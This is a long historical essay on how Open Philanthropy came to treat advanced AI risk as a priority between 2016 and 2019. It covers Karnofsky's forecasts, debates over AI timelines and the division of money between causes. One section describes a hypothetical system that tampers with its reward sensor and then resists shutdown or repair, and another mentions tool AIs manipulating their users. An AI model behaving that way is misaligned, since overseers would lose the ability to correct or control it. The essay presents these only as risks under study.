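# Open Philanthropy's early writing on advanced AI risk, 2016 to 2019

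## The 2016 decision to make AI risk a priority

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker in San Francisco whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It made its first grant for research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence in 2015. In 2016 it made these risks a major priority, when its staff knew of only one other large private funder in the area, Elon Musk. Over the next three years it published its reasons at length and made larger grants.

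The organisation grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. According to GiveWell (2017), the organisation began as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. Its staff first called the work GiveWell Labs, then the Open Philanthropy Project. It took its present name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025, when it reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

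Open Philanthropy's staff compare causes on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, since a dollar usually does more where others give little. Tractability is how much additional progress philanthropic funding could bring about.

In April 2016, a month before the AI announcement, Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's view of risk in an essay, *Hits-Based Giving*. Suppose one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of doing nothing. Both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one. Karnofsky thought the risky kind would often be the better choice. Foundations can wait decades for a result and don't need to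 make a profit, and a few past gambles, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research before the Green Revolution, did enough good to make up for many failures. He was willing to back work with more than a 90% chance of failing. A funder who takes this approach can't insist on strong evidence in advance or defer to expert opinion, which makes it hard to tell good bets from bad ones. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, an outsider offered $1,500 for a study that would count the successes.

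### From sceptic to advocate

Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI in 2007, from people who would later belong to the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do as much good as possible. They pointed him to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute was concerned with the value alignment problem, which is how to give a very powerful AI system objectives that match human values. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long personal account from 2016, Karnofsky recalled that he found the topic fascinating and could see the basic logic, but hesitated because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the argument. He assumed the experts had a good rebuttal and weren't bothering to give it.

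Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Much of his case rested on the difference between a tool and an agent, which he then thought rebutted the argument for AI risk. Both kinds of program use data to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P. An agent then carries out A, while a tool only displays A to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driver free to ignore it. Practically all software worked like this, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like this too. He thought a tool would be far safer than an agent, however carefully programmers had designed the agent's goals.

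He had two further objections to the institute's argument. If someone switched on an all-powerful agent with supposedly "friendly" goals, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof of its safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant to AI as people actually built it. He objected to the organisation itself too, which had few impressive endorsements and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Some supporters told him that the stakes justified a donation even at a tiny probability of success, but he and the institute's own leading figures rejected that reasoning.

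None of this was an argument that advanced AI would be safe. Karnofsky thought agents were, if anything, more dangerous than the institute did, so his argument depended heavily on the claim that developers would build tools instead. He had considered the objection that people racing for power would build agents anyway, and answered that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory as well. Tools also pose risks. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that a system limited to answering questions might still manipulate its users, and that people can misuse a safe system.

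Machine learning weakened the distinction between tools and agents, in Karnofsky's view. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, an agent may be much easier to build than a tool. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers, which a tool's user needs to see. Developers later turned their language models into agents.

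Karnofsky's larger change of mind was about what the experts' silence meant. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people who worked in machine learning and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason to dismiss it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before release, found it close to what the institute had been saying for years, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it drew a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak and saw no AI researcher use the tool argument. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute organised a conference in Puerto Rico, and reports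 from it persuaded him that experts had no unstated rebuttal and that no academic field was responsible for the question.

This is good evidence about the experts, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Open Philanthropy's August 2015 cause review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the difficulty. After the conference, prominent researchers had signed an open letter calling for work to keep AI robust and beneficial. A document linked to the letter included loss of control among many other topics. The reviewers reasoned that if the signatories meant to support research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern. By this reasoning, only public dissent would have counted against the cause, and people who pay no attention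 to a question seldom dissent publicly.

By March 2015 Open Philanthropy had accepted that AI risk was a problem, but it ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks. This was partly because Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI research, and it was unclear what that would leave to fund. Part of the answer came from the institute's grant competition, in which about 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million and only $6 million was available. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, enough to cover all the proposals the panel thought strongest, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Staff also saw the competition as a way to build the field, and wanted the academics who entered to feel that applying had been worthwhile.

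*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, September 2016) summarises how Karnofsky's views had changed. He now thought AI risk was important, and he trusted the effective altruism community more because it had noticed the problem early. He also no longer believed that good ideas almost always need feedback loops, meaning repeated trial and correction, because he had read about too many historical figures who seemed to get far by reasoning alone. His favourite example was Jeremy Bentham, who argued early for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women.

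Karnofsky acknowledged that these changes had helped cause one another, which calls for some caution. If the AI argument improves someone's opinion of the community behind it, and that better opinion then makes the argument more credible to them, they have counted some of the evidence twice.

### The case of May 2016

Karnofsky announced the decision in May 2016 in a post titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. In it, he went through the three tests in turn.

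Karnofsky's case for the importance of AI risk depended on his forecast of at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. He expected progress in AI to be good on the whole and did not think the systems of 2016 posed the risks he had in mind. But he judged the stakes to be so much higher than in any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had looked at that they more than made up for a probability of only 10%. He considered 20 years urgent because philanthropy is slow, and fields and institutions take a long time to grow. He would still have funded the area if he had thought the chance negligible, but he would not have ranked it so high.

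Karnofsky divided the main risks into misuse and accidents. AI could speed up the development of some enormously powerful technology, which authoritarians or terrorists could then misuse. He called the potential damage nearly limitless and possibly permanent. Accidents could happen if systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Programmers may specify the wrong goal, or a system may fail to notice that its circumstances have changed. Bad behaviour can be hard to tell from clever behaviour, and may appear only in the real world, after the system has passed its tests. Developers in a race would be tempted to skip precautions. Karnofsky gave less weight to job losses and inequality because they would probably develop gradually, were unlikely to be catastrophic on a global scale and already had more people working on them.

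His example of an accident starts from a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari games. The program received the game score as its reward and learned which controller inputs raised the score. A much more capable system whose actions reach beyond a video game could find a better solution. It could alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always shows the maximum, then avoid being shut down or repaired for as long as possible. Formally, this is a correct solution to the problem its designers set. Tests on weaker versions might not reveal this behavior, because a system would need sophistication and a lot of real-world data to discover it. The research challenge is to design a system that pursues an actual goal in the world, which it can observe only indirectly, instead of a signal it can tamper with.

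The 2015 cause review had listed almost the same behaviour as a reason for hope. The reviewers thought a system that hacked its own reward might do that instead of anything dangerous to the rest of the world. In Karnofsky's example, however, the system also resists being shut down. Whether reward tampering is a harmless malfunction or a catastrophe depends largely on whether the system would defend the tampering against people trying to undo it.

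Karnofsky's rough impression was that the overall likelihood of such a global catastrophe was not high, because he expected people to take measures against it. He added that he could imagine changing his view significantly within a year or so. The argument therefore rests on a modest probability of an enormous loss. This differs from the tiny-probability reasoning he had rejected in 2012, since 10% is not tiny. How much it differs is unclear, because the 10% covers only the arrival of transformative AI, and he did not estimate the chance of catastrophe once it arrives.

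Karnofsky was more confident that the risks were neglected. A few organisations worked on them, most with ties to effective altruism, and few of their people had much experience in mainstream machine learning. Academic researchers had little incentive to study them. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit AI company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He wanted leading AI researchers to work on the technical problems, and institutions with policy expertise to think through how governments and companies should respond to different scenarios.

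Tractability had been his biggest reservation. For a long time he gave significant weight to the objection that AI would change so much before it became transformative that early technical work would probably be irrelevant. He gave two reasons for moving away from this view. First, the objection is much weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, which is the scenario that matters most. Second, conversations about open technical problems had convinced him that plenty of work was worth doing whatever the timing, such as teaching systems to infer human values from behaviour, making their reasoning easier to understand, and getting them to cope with, or at least detect, situations unlike their training.

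The first of these reasons depends on its forecast, and the objection still holds if timelines are slower. Karnofsky thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than 100 years away. For that case, he argued that funding early research, even if it led nowhere, would increase the number of technically trained people who thought about the risks and would be available when needed. This argument is plausible, but almost no result could refute it. Karnofsky partly addressed this problem by adding that the field would grow best if its people were doing good and plausibly useful work.

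### Consultation, staff and planned grants

Before publishing, Open Philanthropy discussed its plans with AI researchers it did not already know well, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. Staff requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time of the post. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most people seemed broadly supportive. Karnofsky became slightly more positive about the cause.

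The word "slightly" seems right. The conversations were often short, and because they were confidential, nobody outside Open Philanthropy can check the summary. A few prominent researchers whom staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, which biases the sample towards agreement. Most of those who did talk had spent little time on the question, so their support was closer to a lack of objection.

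Open Philanthropy then committed mainly staff time to AI risk. It had more money than staff to spend it well, and it could make few grants in this field without long preparation, which would normally have counted against a cause. Karnofsky nevertheless committed more senior staff time to AI that year than to any other area, and promised a formal review after about a year. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the Future of Life Institute and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, would work on AI full time, and that he and his colleague Nick Beckstead would give it significant time.

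Staff expected to look for grants of these kinds:

- "shovel-ready" grants, which need little investigation, to organisations and researchers already working on the risks
- technical research on accident risk, through academic centres, calls for proposals, workshops or support for individuals
- independent analysis of strategy and policy, including misuse risk
- "pipeline building", such as fellowships for people who would know both machine learning and the risks in depth
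- anything else promising that turned up, including work on AI issues outside the main risks

Open Philanthropy planned to favour work that could prove useful in many scenarios over work that depended on a precise prediction, and to concentrate on misuse and accidents involving transformative AI, where the stakes were highest. It would rely on AI researchers to judge technical merit. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have joined the Future of Life Institute's competition if its own nontechnical staff had had to pick the winners. He also wanted it to consult widely before making any major grant and to acknowledge the benefits of AI in its public statements.

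### The reservations

Karnofsky listed the weak points of the decision himself. The timeline was highly debatable, and he had not been able to publish everything that went into it. Companies and academics might do all the necessary work without philanthropic help. Catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy to prevent, or the technology might be too distant and too poorly understood for anyone to prepare for it.

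Karnofsky also worried that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community were an echo chamber that reinforced his views. He had reason to worry. GiveWell disclosed at the time that one applicant in the Future of Life Institute's competition was a friend of several staff members and a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. MIRI had submitted two proposals, and its former director, Luke Muehlhauser, now worked for GiveWell as an analyst. Karnofsky shared a house with Beckstead, who had come from the Future of Humanity Institute.

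He argued in the essay on hits-based giving that excluding friends would mean losing advice from some of the people whose opinions he valued most. Staff would instead tell the decision-maker about their connections, seek out the best counterarguments and get input from colleagues without such ties. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with, so outsiders lost one way to judge how well these safeguards worked.

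Holden Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. It could slow down systems that did much good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He thought alarming press coverage made such regulation more likely, and that people with grants to study misuse would have an incentive to attract attention. But he considered premature regulation a risk already, so he was open to funding credible analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if the analysts only argued against intervention for the foreseeable future.

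In May 2023 Open Philanthropy (2023) announced that Karnofsky was taking three months' leave to work on AI safety full time and to research safety standards for AI labs. In 2016 he had counted on people to take precautions as the technology came close, and someone fully confident of that would have had little reason to spend three months on standards. This is at best indirect evidence that his views had changed, because a lab can adopt a standard without any law, and the announcement did not retract his judgement of regulation or his estimate of accident risk. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024.

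## The forecast of transformative AI and the lessons of past predictions

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He explained why he gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

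- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology centred on AI that becomes the main driver of such a transition

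Karnofsky wanted a less demanding term than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means AI that could match or outdo an ordinary person in most occupations. A system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would fall short of HLMI, but it might still speed up science enough to count as transformative. The broader term makes the forecast more likely to come true, since there are more ways to meet it, but also harder to settle. Historians may take decades to agree on what drove a transition, so people in 2036 could still disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

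### How Karnofsky reached 10%

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also lead to an estimate of at least 10%, and he was highly confident that it would lead to one of at least 1%. He gave no date by which he thought transformative AI was more likely than not to be developed.

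Karnofsky looked first at surveys of experts. He found the TOP100 survey most useful. In it, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For the 10% chance, the median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within the 20 years of Karnofsky's forecast. But he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. Their dates may have been too early, because people who agree to answer such questions may be unusually excited about AI. They may also have projected past progress forward without allowing for the money and researchers then entering the field, which would make their dates too late.

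He found trends in computing even less informative. Affordable computers had perhaps already matched the processing power of a human brain, or had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years, but this is little evidence of whether anyone will know how to program them.

Karnofsky gave more weight to the recent record of deep learning, a general method for fitting very complex models to data. In the main image recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, lower than a trained human's 5.1%. Error rates in transcribing one standard set of recorded speech fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Deep learning had contributed to all of these results. Karnofsky thought AI might need only one to three more breakthroughs as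 general as deep learning, rather than a separate insight for each kind of intellectual work, as many people assumed.

To judge how plausible that was, he relied on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were early-career researchers and close friends of his. With three other researchers, they listed "core open problems", the kinds of human reasoning that machines could not yet do. It was not clear that the list was long or that any of the problems would take decades of trial and error to solve, and several seemed like they might share a solution. Taken together, the views of the people working on the list suggested at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

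Karnofsky published the same figure. He said the surveys and computing trends would not have justified it by themselves, so the forecast is largely the judgement of six people. He acknowledged that his advisers did not represent the field.

### Pascal's Mugging and the sceptical outsider

Karnofsky had earlier argued against "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone demands action on an enormous stake because nobody can show that its probability is tiny. He thought his forecast was different because it came from an investigation that could have turned out otherwise. He would have lowered his odds if the advisers had found more open problems, or more varied ones, or had given lower odds themselves. Much later dates in the surveys would also have changed his thinking. He also thought he could distinguish a 10% chance from smaller ones. For example, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower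 chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

This is a good answer to the charge of Pascal's Mugging, because Karnofsky could name findings that would have lowered his estimate, although he listed them only after the investigation. Elsewhere in the essay he came closer to the reasoning he rejected. He wrote that a probability below 10% would have "no solid justification I can identify", which puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. A sceptic could reply that revolutions of this size are rare, since two in 10,000 years is about 0.4% for any 20-year period. Karnofsky responded that the industrial revolution happened within the last 300 years, and that each revolution arguably made another more likely. One in 300 years is nearly 7% for a 20-year period, although a period chosen to include the last revolution will always make revolutions look frequent. History alone can therefore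 support a starting point well below 10% or one not far from it, so the case for at least 10% also depends on the advisers' judgement.

Karnofsky did not expect outsiders to find that judgement convincing. It came from many undocumented conversations, and even a reader who had the list of open problems would struggle to tell whether the advisers had chosen the right problems. The only remedies he could think of were for readers to become experts themselves or to build up the same trust in their own experts. Some of the secrecy was deliberate, at least later. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. The speakers asked for confidentiality because they feared that others would learn that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

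### Muehlhauser's review of past AI forecasts

AI researchers had made confident predictions before and been badly wrong. Muehlhauser (2016) studied that history for Open Philanthropy in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* He read or skimmed several histories of the field, traced many published predictions to their original sources, and considered how he would have reacted to them at the time.

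He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation".

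Muehlhauser thought that later writers had exaggerated some of this hype. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a colleague at another laboratory said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could roam the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. These are good reasons not to rely on the quotation, though Minsky's own words from 1967 were also optimistic.

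Muehlhauser's defence of Simon is weaker. In 1960 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubted that this meant anything like HLMI, because Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better, provided the machine is more valuable elsewhere, so Simon's claim about what machines could do was as bold as it sounds.

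A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better picture of ordinary opinion. Of those who answered, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. More than half therefore expected them by 2022, which was too early, though most respondents were far more cautious than Simon.

The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. By 1986, one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser found little sign that researchers thought such programs would soon lead to HLMI. AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter", at a 1984 panel where senior figures warned their colleagues against overselling.

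The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of AI research in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented. Muehlhauser had expected to side with the researchers, but after reading the report he judged Dreyfus largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that he would have believed the early hype about AI if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists, but that more than 40 hours of serious work would probably have made him a sceptic. He admitted that he could not know this, because he already knew how the next 50 years had gone when he read Dreyfus.

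Muehlhauser also sorted a collection of 65 individual forecasts into four groups, but his counts for the groups add up to 75. He listed 5 forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a circle of futurists from the 1990s, 23 from interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel, and 29 others. The last number should almost certainly be 19, because he also wrote that the three named groups made up about 70% of the collection, and their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65. The error does not affect his conclusion that the collection is too narrow to support strong claims about how people forecast AI.

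Karnofsky concluded from the review that researchers had been too optimistic in one period, and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them, but that they had been fairly cautious since the 1970s. He therefore saw little reason in this history to be more sceptical than he already was of people enthusiastic about their own field.

The evidence for the later period is thin, however. The collection has only three individual forecasts of anything like HLMI between 1971 and 1992, which could mean that researchers were cautious or that they did not publish their guesses. Muehlhauser had concentrated on the early years and listed the 1970s through the 2000s as work still to do. One large failure followed by few forecasts does not show that forecasters had improved, but it also doesn't rule out the 10% chance of transformative AI that Karnofsky's argument required.

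### Later studies of forecasting

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) next asked whether anyone can forecast ten or more years ahead. He reported that he had found it hard to learn much from past attempts, even after commissioning a new study of them. Forecasts were often too vague to check. A 1980 prediction that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 was precise, but a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 could mean almost anything. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were or had much incentive to be accurate, and there were usually no forecasts from a simple method to compare theirs with. Even the psychologist Philip Tetlock's well-known studies helped little. Most questions in one study covered one to six months, and only a few ten-year forecasts in the other had come due when he published its results in 2005.

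Karnofsky's forecast avoids some of these faults because it includes a probability and a deadline. But someone must still judge what counts as transformative AI, and a single prediction cannot show whether he is generally reliable as a forecaster.

Shorter forecasts are easier to score. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their average score was 0.701, where zero is the score for treating every outcome in the allowed range as equally likely. Comparable questions across the site averaged 2.17, so the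 forecasters did only a little better than chance, even with prize money on offer.

Prieto doubted that some of the questions measured AI progress. Several, for example, concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The benchmark results are still a useful counterexample to the overoptimism of the 1960s, because the forecasters expected too little progress. They are weaker evidence about a 20-year forecast. Accuracy did not clearly fall with longer horizons, but the comparison was between questions with horizons of less than a year and those with horizons of about two years.

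### The forecast after ten years

Half of Karnofsky's 20 years had passed by May 2026. AI has not yet caused a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution and cannot yet do most of the world's jobs, but it has improved quickly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI could often complete very large software engineering tasks if their results were easy to check. The results of most jobs are harder to check.

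The same forecaster gave a bit less than a 30% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, about double the previous estimate. Such automation would come close to Karnofsky's description of AI that does everything a scientist does, although in only one field.

No outcome in 2036 can show that "at least 10%" was wrong, because a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by then leaves a 90% chance that it does not. Karnofsky's reasoning is easier to test, and it has held up well. He thought that extending deep learning might solve many of the open problems and that a few general methods might work across a great many tasks. Today's strongest models are general-purpose systems that developers built this way. Dreyfus was right about the methods of the 1960s, but the optimists had the better argument in 2016.

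### Were the timelines too long?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky made the opposite complaint in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that Open Philanthropy had expected AI too late and worried about it too little, and that these mistaken beliefs had controlled its funding. He invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong. His main evidence on timelines was the 2020 "biological anchors" report by Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need and when someone could afford it. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* records her best guess as an 18% chance by 2036 and 50% by 2050.

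Yudkowsky did not think that publicly admitting a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 excused anyone. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling passengers heading for the lifeboats that the ship has a 10% chance of going down within a week.

Some of those who replied to Yudkowsky accepted part of his description. One LessWrong commenter, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed that Open Philanthropy's view around 2020 was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the Oxford effective altruists Yudkowsky was criticising, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra did. His colleague Toby Ord had better evidence about Oxford, because in 2017 he had asked staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to plot when they expected artificial general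 intelligence. The median date among eight people was 2034. This counts against Yudkowsky's charge as it applies to Oxford, but those eight people did not control Open Philanthropy's money.

One reply was evidently by Karnofsky, since its writer described overseeing Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. He said that in 2021, and broadly for several years before, he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now thought it more likely than not by about 2031, and accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. Others thought it was too early to judge. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's definition required AI capable of raising world economic growth to 20% or 30% a year, which he still didn't expect until around 2045.

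Another commenter argued that long timelines had not misdirected the money. He quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was important to how highly Karnofsky ranked the cause. Because the statement was written years before the dispute, it is good evidence that the possibility of early AI helped make AI risk a priority. It does not show how staff later chose between individual grants. On that point, the commenter relied on his own impression that most of the safety funding was aimed at scenarios with earlier AI and higher risk than Yudkowsky described.

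A funder can reasonably have a long median timeline and still spend mainly on preparing for a short one. If AI is 40 years off, other people will have time to deal with it, so money spent now may matter most if AI comes soon. Yudkowsky was unconvinced. He argued in the LessWrong discussion that researchers learn what their funder believes, and that people paid to study a remote possibility "just in case" tend to write papers that do more harm than good.

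In the reply evidently by Karnofsky, the writer said that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time working out what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He recalled that many of the people with the shortest timelines had wanted more money for technical alignment research, less effort on policy and faster spending overall, and he still thought that following their advice would often have made things worse.

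## Worldview diversification and the share of money for AI

Once Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority, it had to decide how much of its money to spend on it, which meant comparing AI with malaria, factory farming and its other causes. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that Open Philanthropy could not simply rank these causes, because any ranking depends on how much animals matter compared with people, how much of a grant's value lies in the far future, and how far to trust calculations based on guesses.

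Karnofsky used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs need not be moral. Two people may agree that the far future matters most, but one funds work against global catastrophes while the other thinks nobody can predict effects so far ahead and prefers to help people in ways that can be measured now.

Karnofsky's main example compared people with hens. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-life-years, or one for every $0.01. For someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. They still do 100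 times as much for someone who values the person's year 100 times as highly, but they are worthless to someone who thinks hens don't matter. The two causes are roughly equal only if a human year is worth around 10,000 hen-years, and Karnofsky thought the right figure was unlikely to fall there.

Comparing worldviews by expected value seems to favour spending everything on the best guess. If one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is right makes it 100 times better in expectation. Open Philanthropy already accepted the risk of achieving nothing in its hits-based giving, so Karnofsky needed a reason to diversify other than avoiding that risk.

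### When spreading the money does more good

One reason to split money among worldviews was diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in causes like AI risk or farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Say a certain sum does five units of good in the best of ten worldviews and one unit in each of the other nine. Giving each worldview that sum would then do 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten sums to the best one would do 2 × 5 = 10.

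The result depends heavily on the number five. If the best worldview is *k* times as good as the others, spreading yields *k* + 9 and concentrating yields 2*k*, so the advantage of spreading disappears at *k* = 9. A funder can also do better than either extreme by giving the favourite a larger share. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good, whatever the starting amount, the units come out as follows:

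| Favourite compared with the others | Equal split | Everything on the favourite | Best possible split | Favourite's share in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as good | 14 | 10 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 9 times as good | 18 | 18 | 22.6 | 72% |
| 100 times as good | 109 | 200 | 202 | 99% |

Some diversification therefore always pays on these assumptions, but at a ratio of 100 the other nine worldviews share about 1% of the money.

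Karnofsky also allowed for mistakes. In his example, one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Open Philanthropy calculated in a footnote that spreading money across the worldviews yields at least 1,008 units, while concentrating it on one yields about 208, because a funder who backs only one has just a 10% chance of having picked the 1,000-unit worldview. However, the example makes all ten equally likely to be that worldview, so it assumes that the funder's best guess doesn't help to find it.

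He accepted that the argument works only for worldviews of fairly similar expected value, and that if one were several orders of magnitude ahead, its lead would probably outweigh diminishing returns. His own example of hens doesn't meet this condition. For anyone who gives even a 1% chance to the view that a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, money spent on hens has 100 times the expected value of money spent on malaria nets. Diminishing returns alone therefore can't explain why Open Philanthropy funded both.

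The far future raises the same problem with much larger numbers. Some people argue that protecting it is the best use of money even if there is a more than 99% chance that their arguments are misguided, because so much is at stake if they are sound. Karnofsky replied that these people have in effect left themselves no realistic possibility of changing their minds. He was also uncertain about how he calculated expected value. He compared this to "cluster thinking", weighing several lines of argument without letting any single one dominate, and on that basis he put the plausible worldviews "in the same ballpark".

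This reply explains how Karnofsky made up his mind, but it gives someone who thinks the far future matters most little reason to agree. Doubts about a calculation justify trusting its answer less, but they don't obviously show that the true answer is close to the value of malaria nets. Yet a funder who accepts the calculation must spend the whole budget on whichever cause has the highest estimate anyone can defend, which is close to the Pascal's Mugging that Karnofsky had rejected.

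### Agreements, options and a track record

Karnofsky's second argument did not depend on a common measure of good. He imagined people with different values negotiating before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the others will fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. If ten times the money does twice the good, the rich person loses only half of the good they could have done for their own cause, and the others gain enormously. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compared this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split the winnings.

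I. e., the agreement is a bargain that nobody actually made, and its terms depend on who gets a seat at the table.

Karnofsky wanted to include the worldviews he found highly plausible, but a reader who finds one of them implausible has no reason to give it a share of the money.

Karnofsky's remaining reasons were practical. Staff who already know a cause can expand it quickly if Open Philanthropy later comes to favour it, and his changes of mind showed that this could happen. Working in several causes would also make Open Philanthropy useful to donors with other beliefs, and easier to judge. Karnofsky thought AI funding would more likely than not have no impact, so a funder that backed only AI might never learn whether its judgement was good. With ten long shots, it could reasonably hope for one or two successes. He admitted that ten is still a small number. If each had an independent 10%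 chance of success, all ten would fail about 35% of the time, so even total failure would be weak evidence about the funder's judgement.

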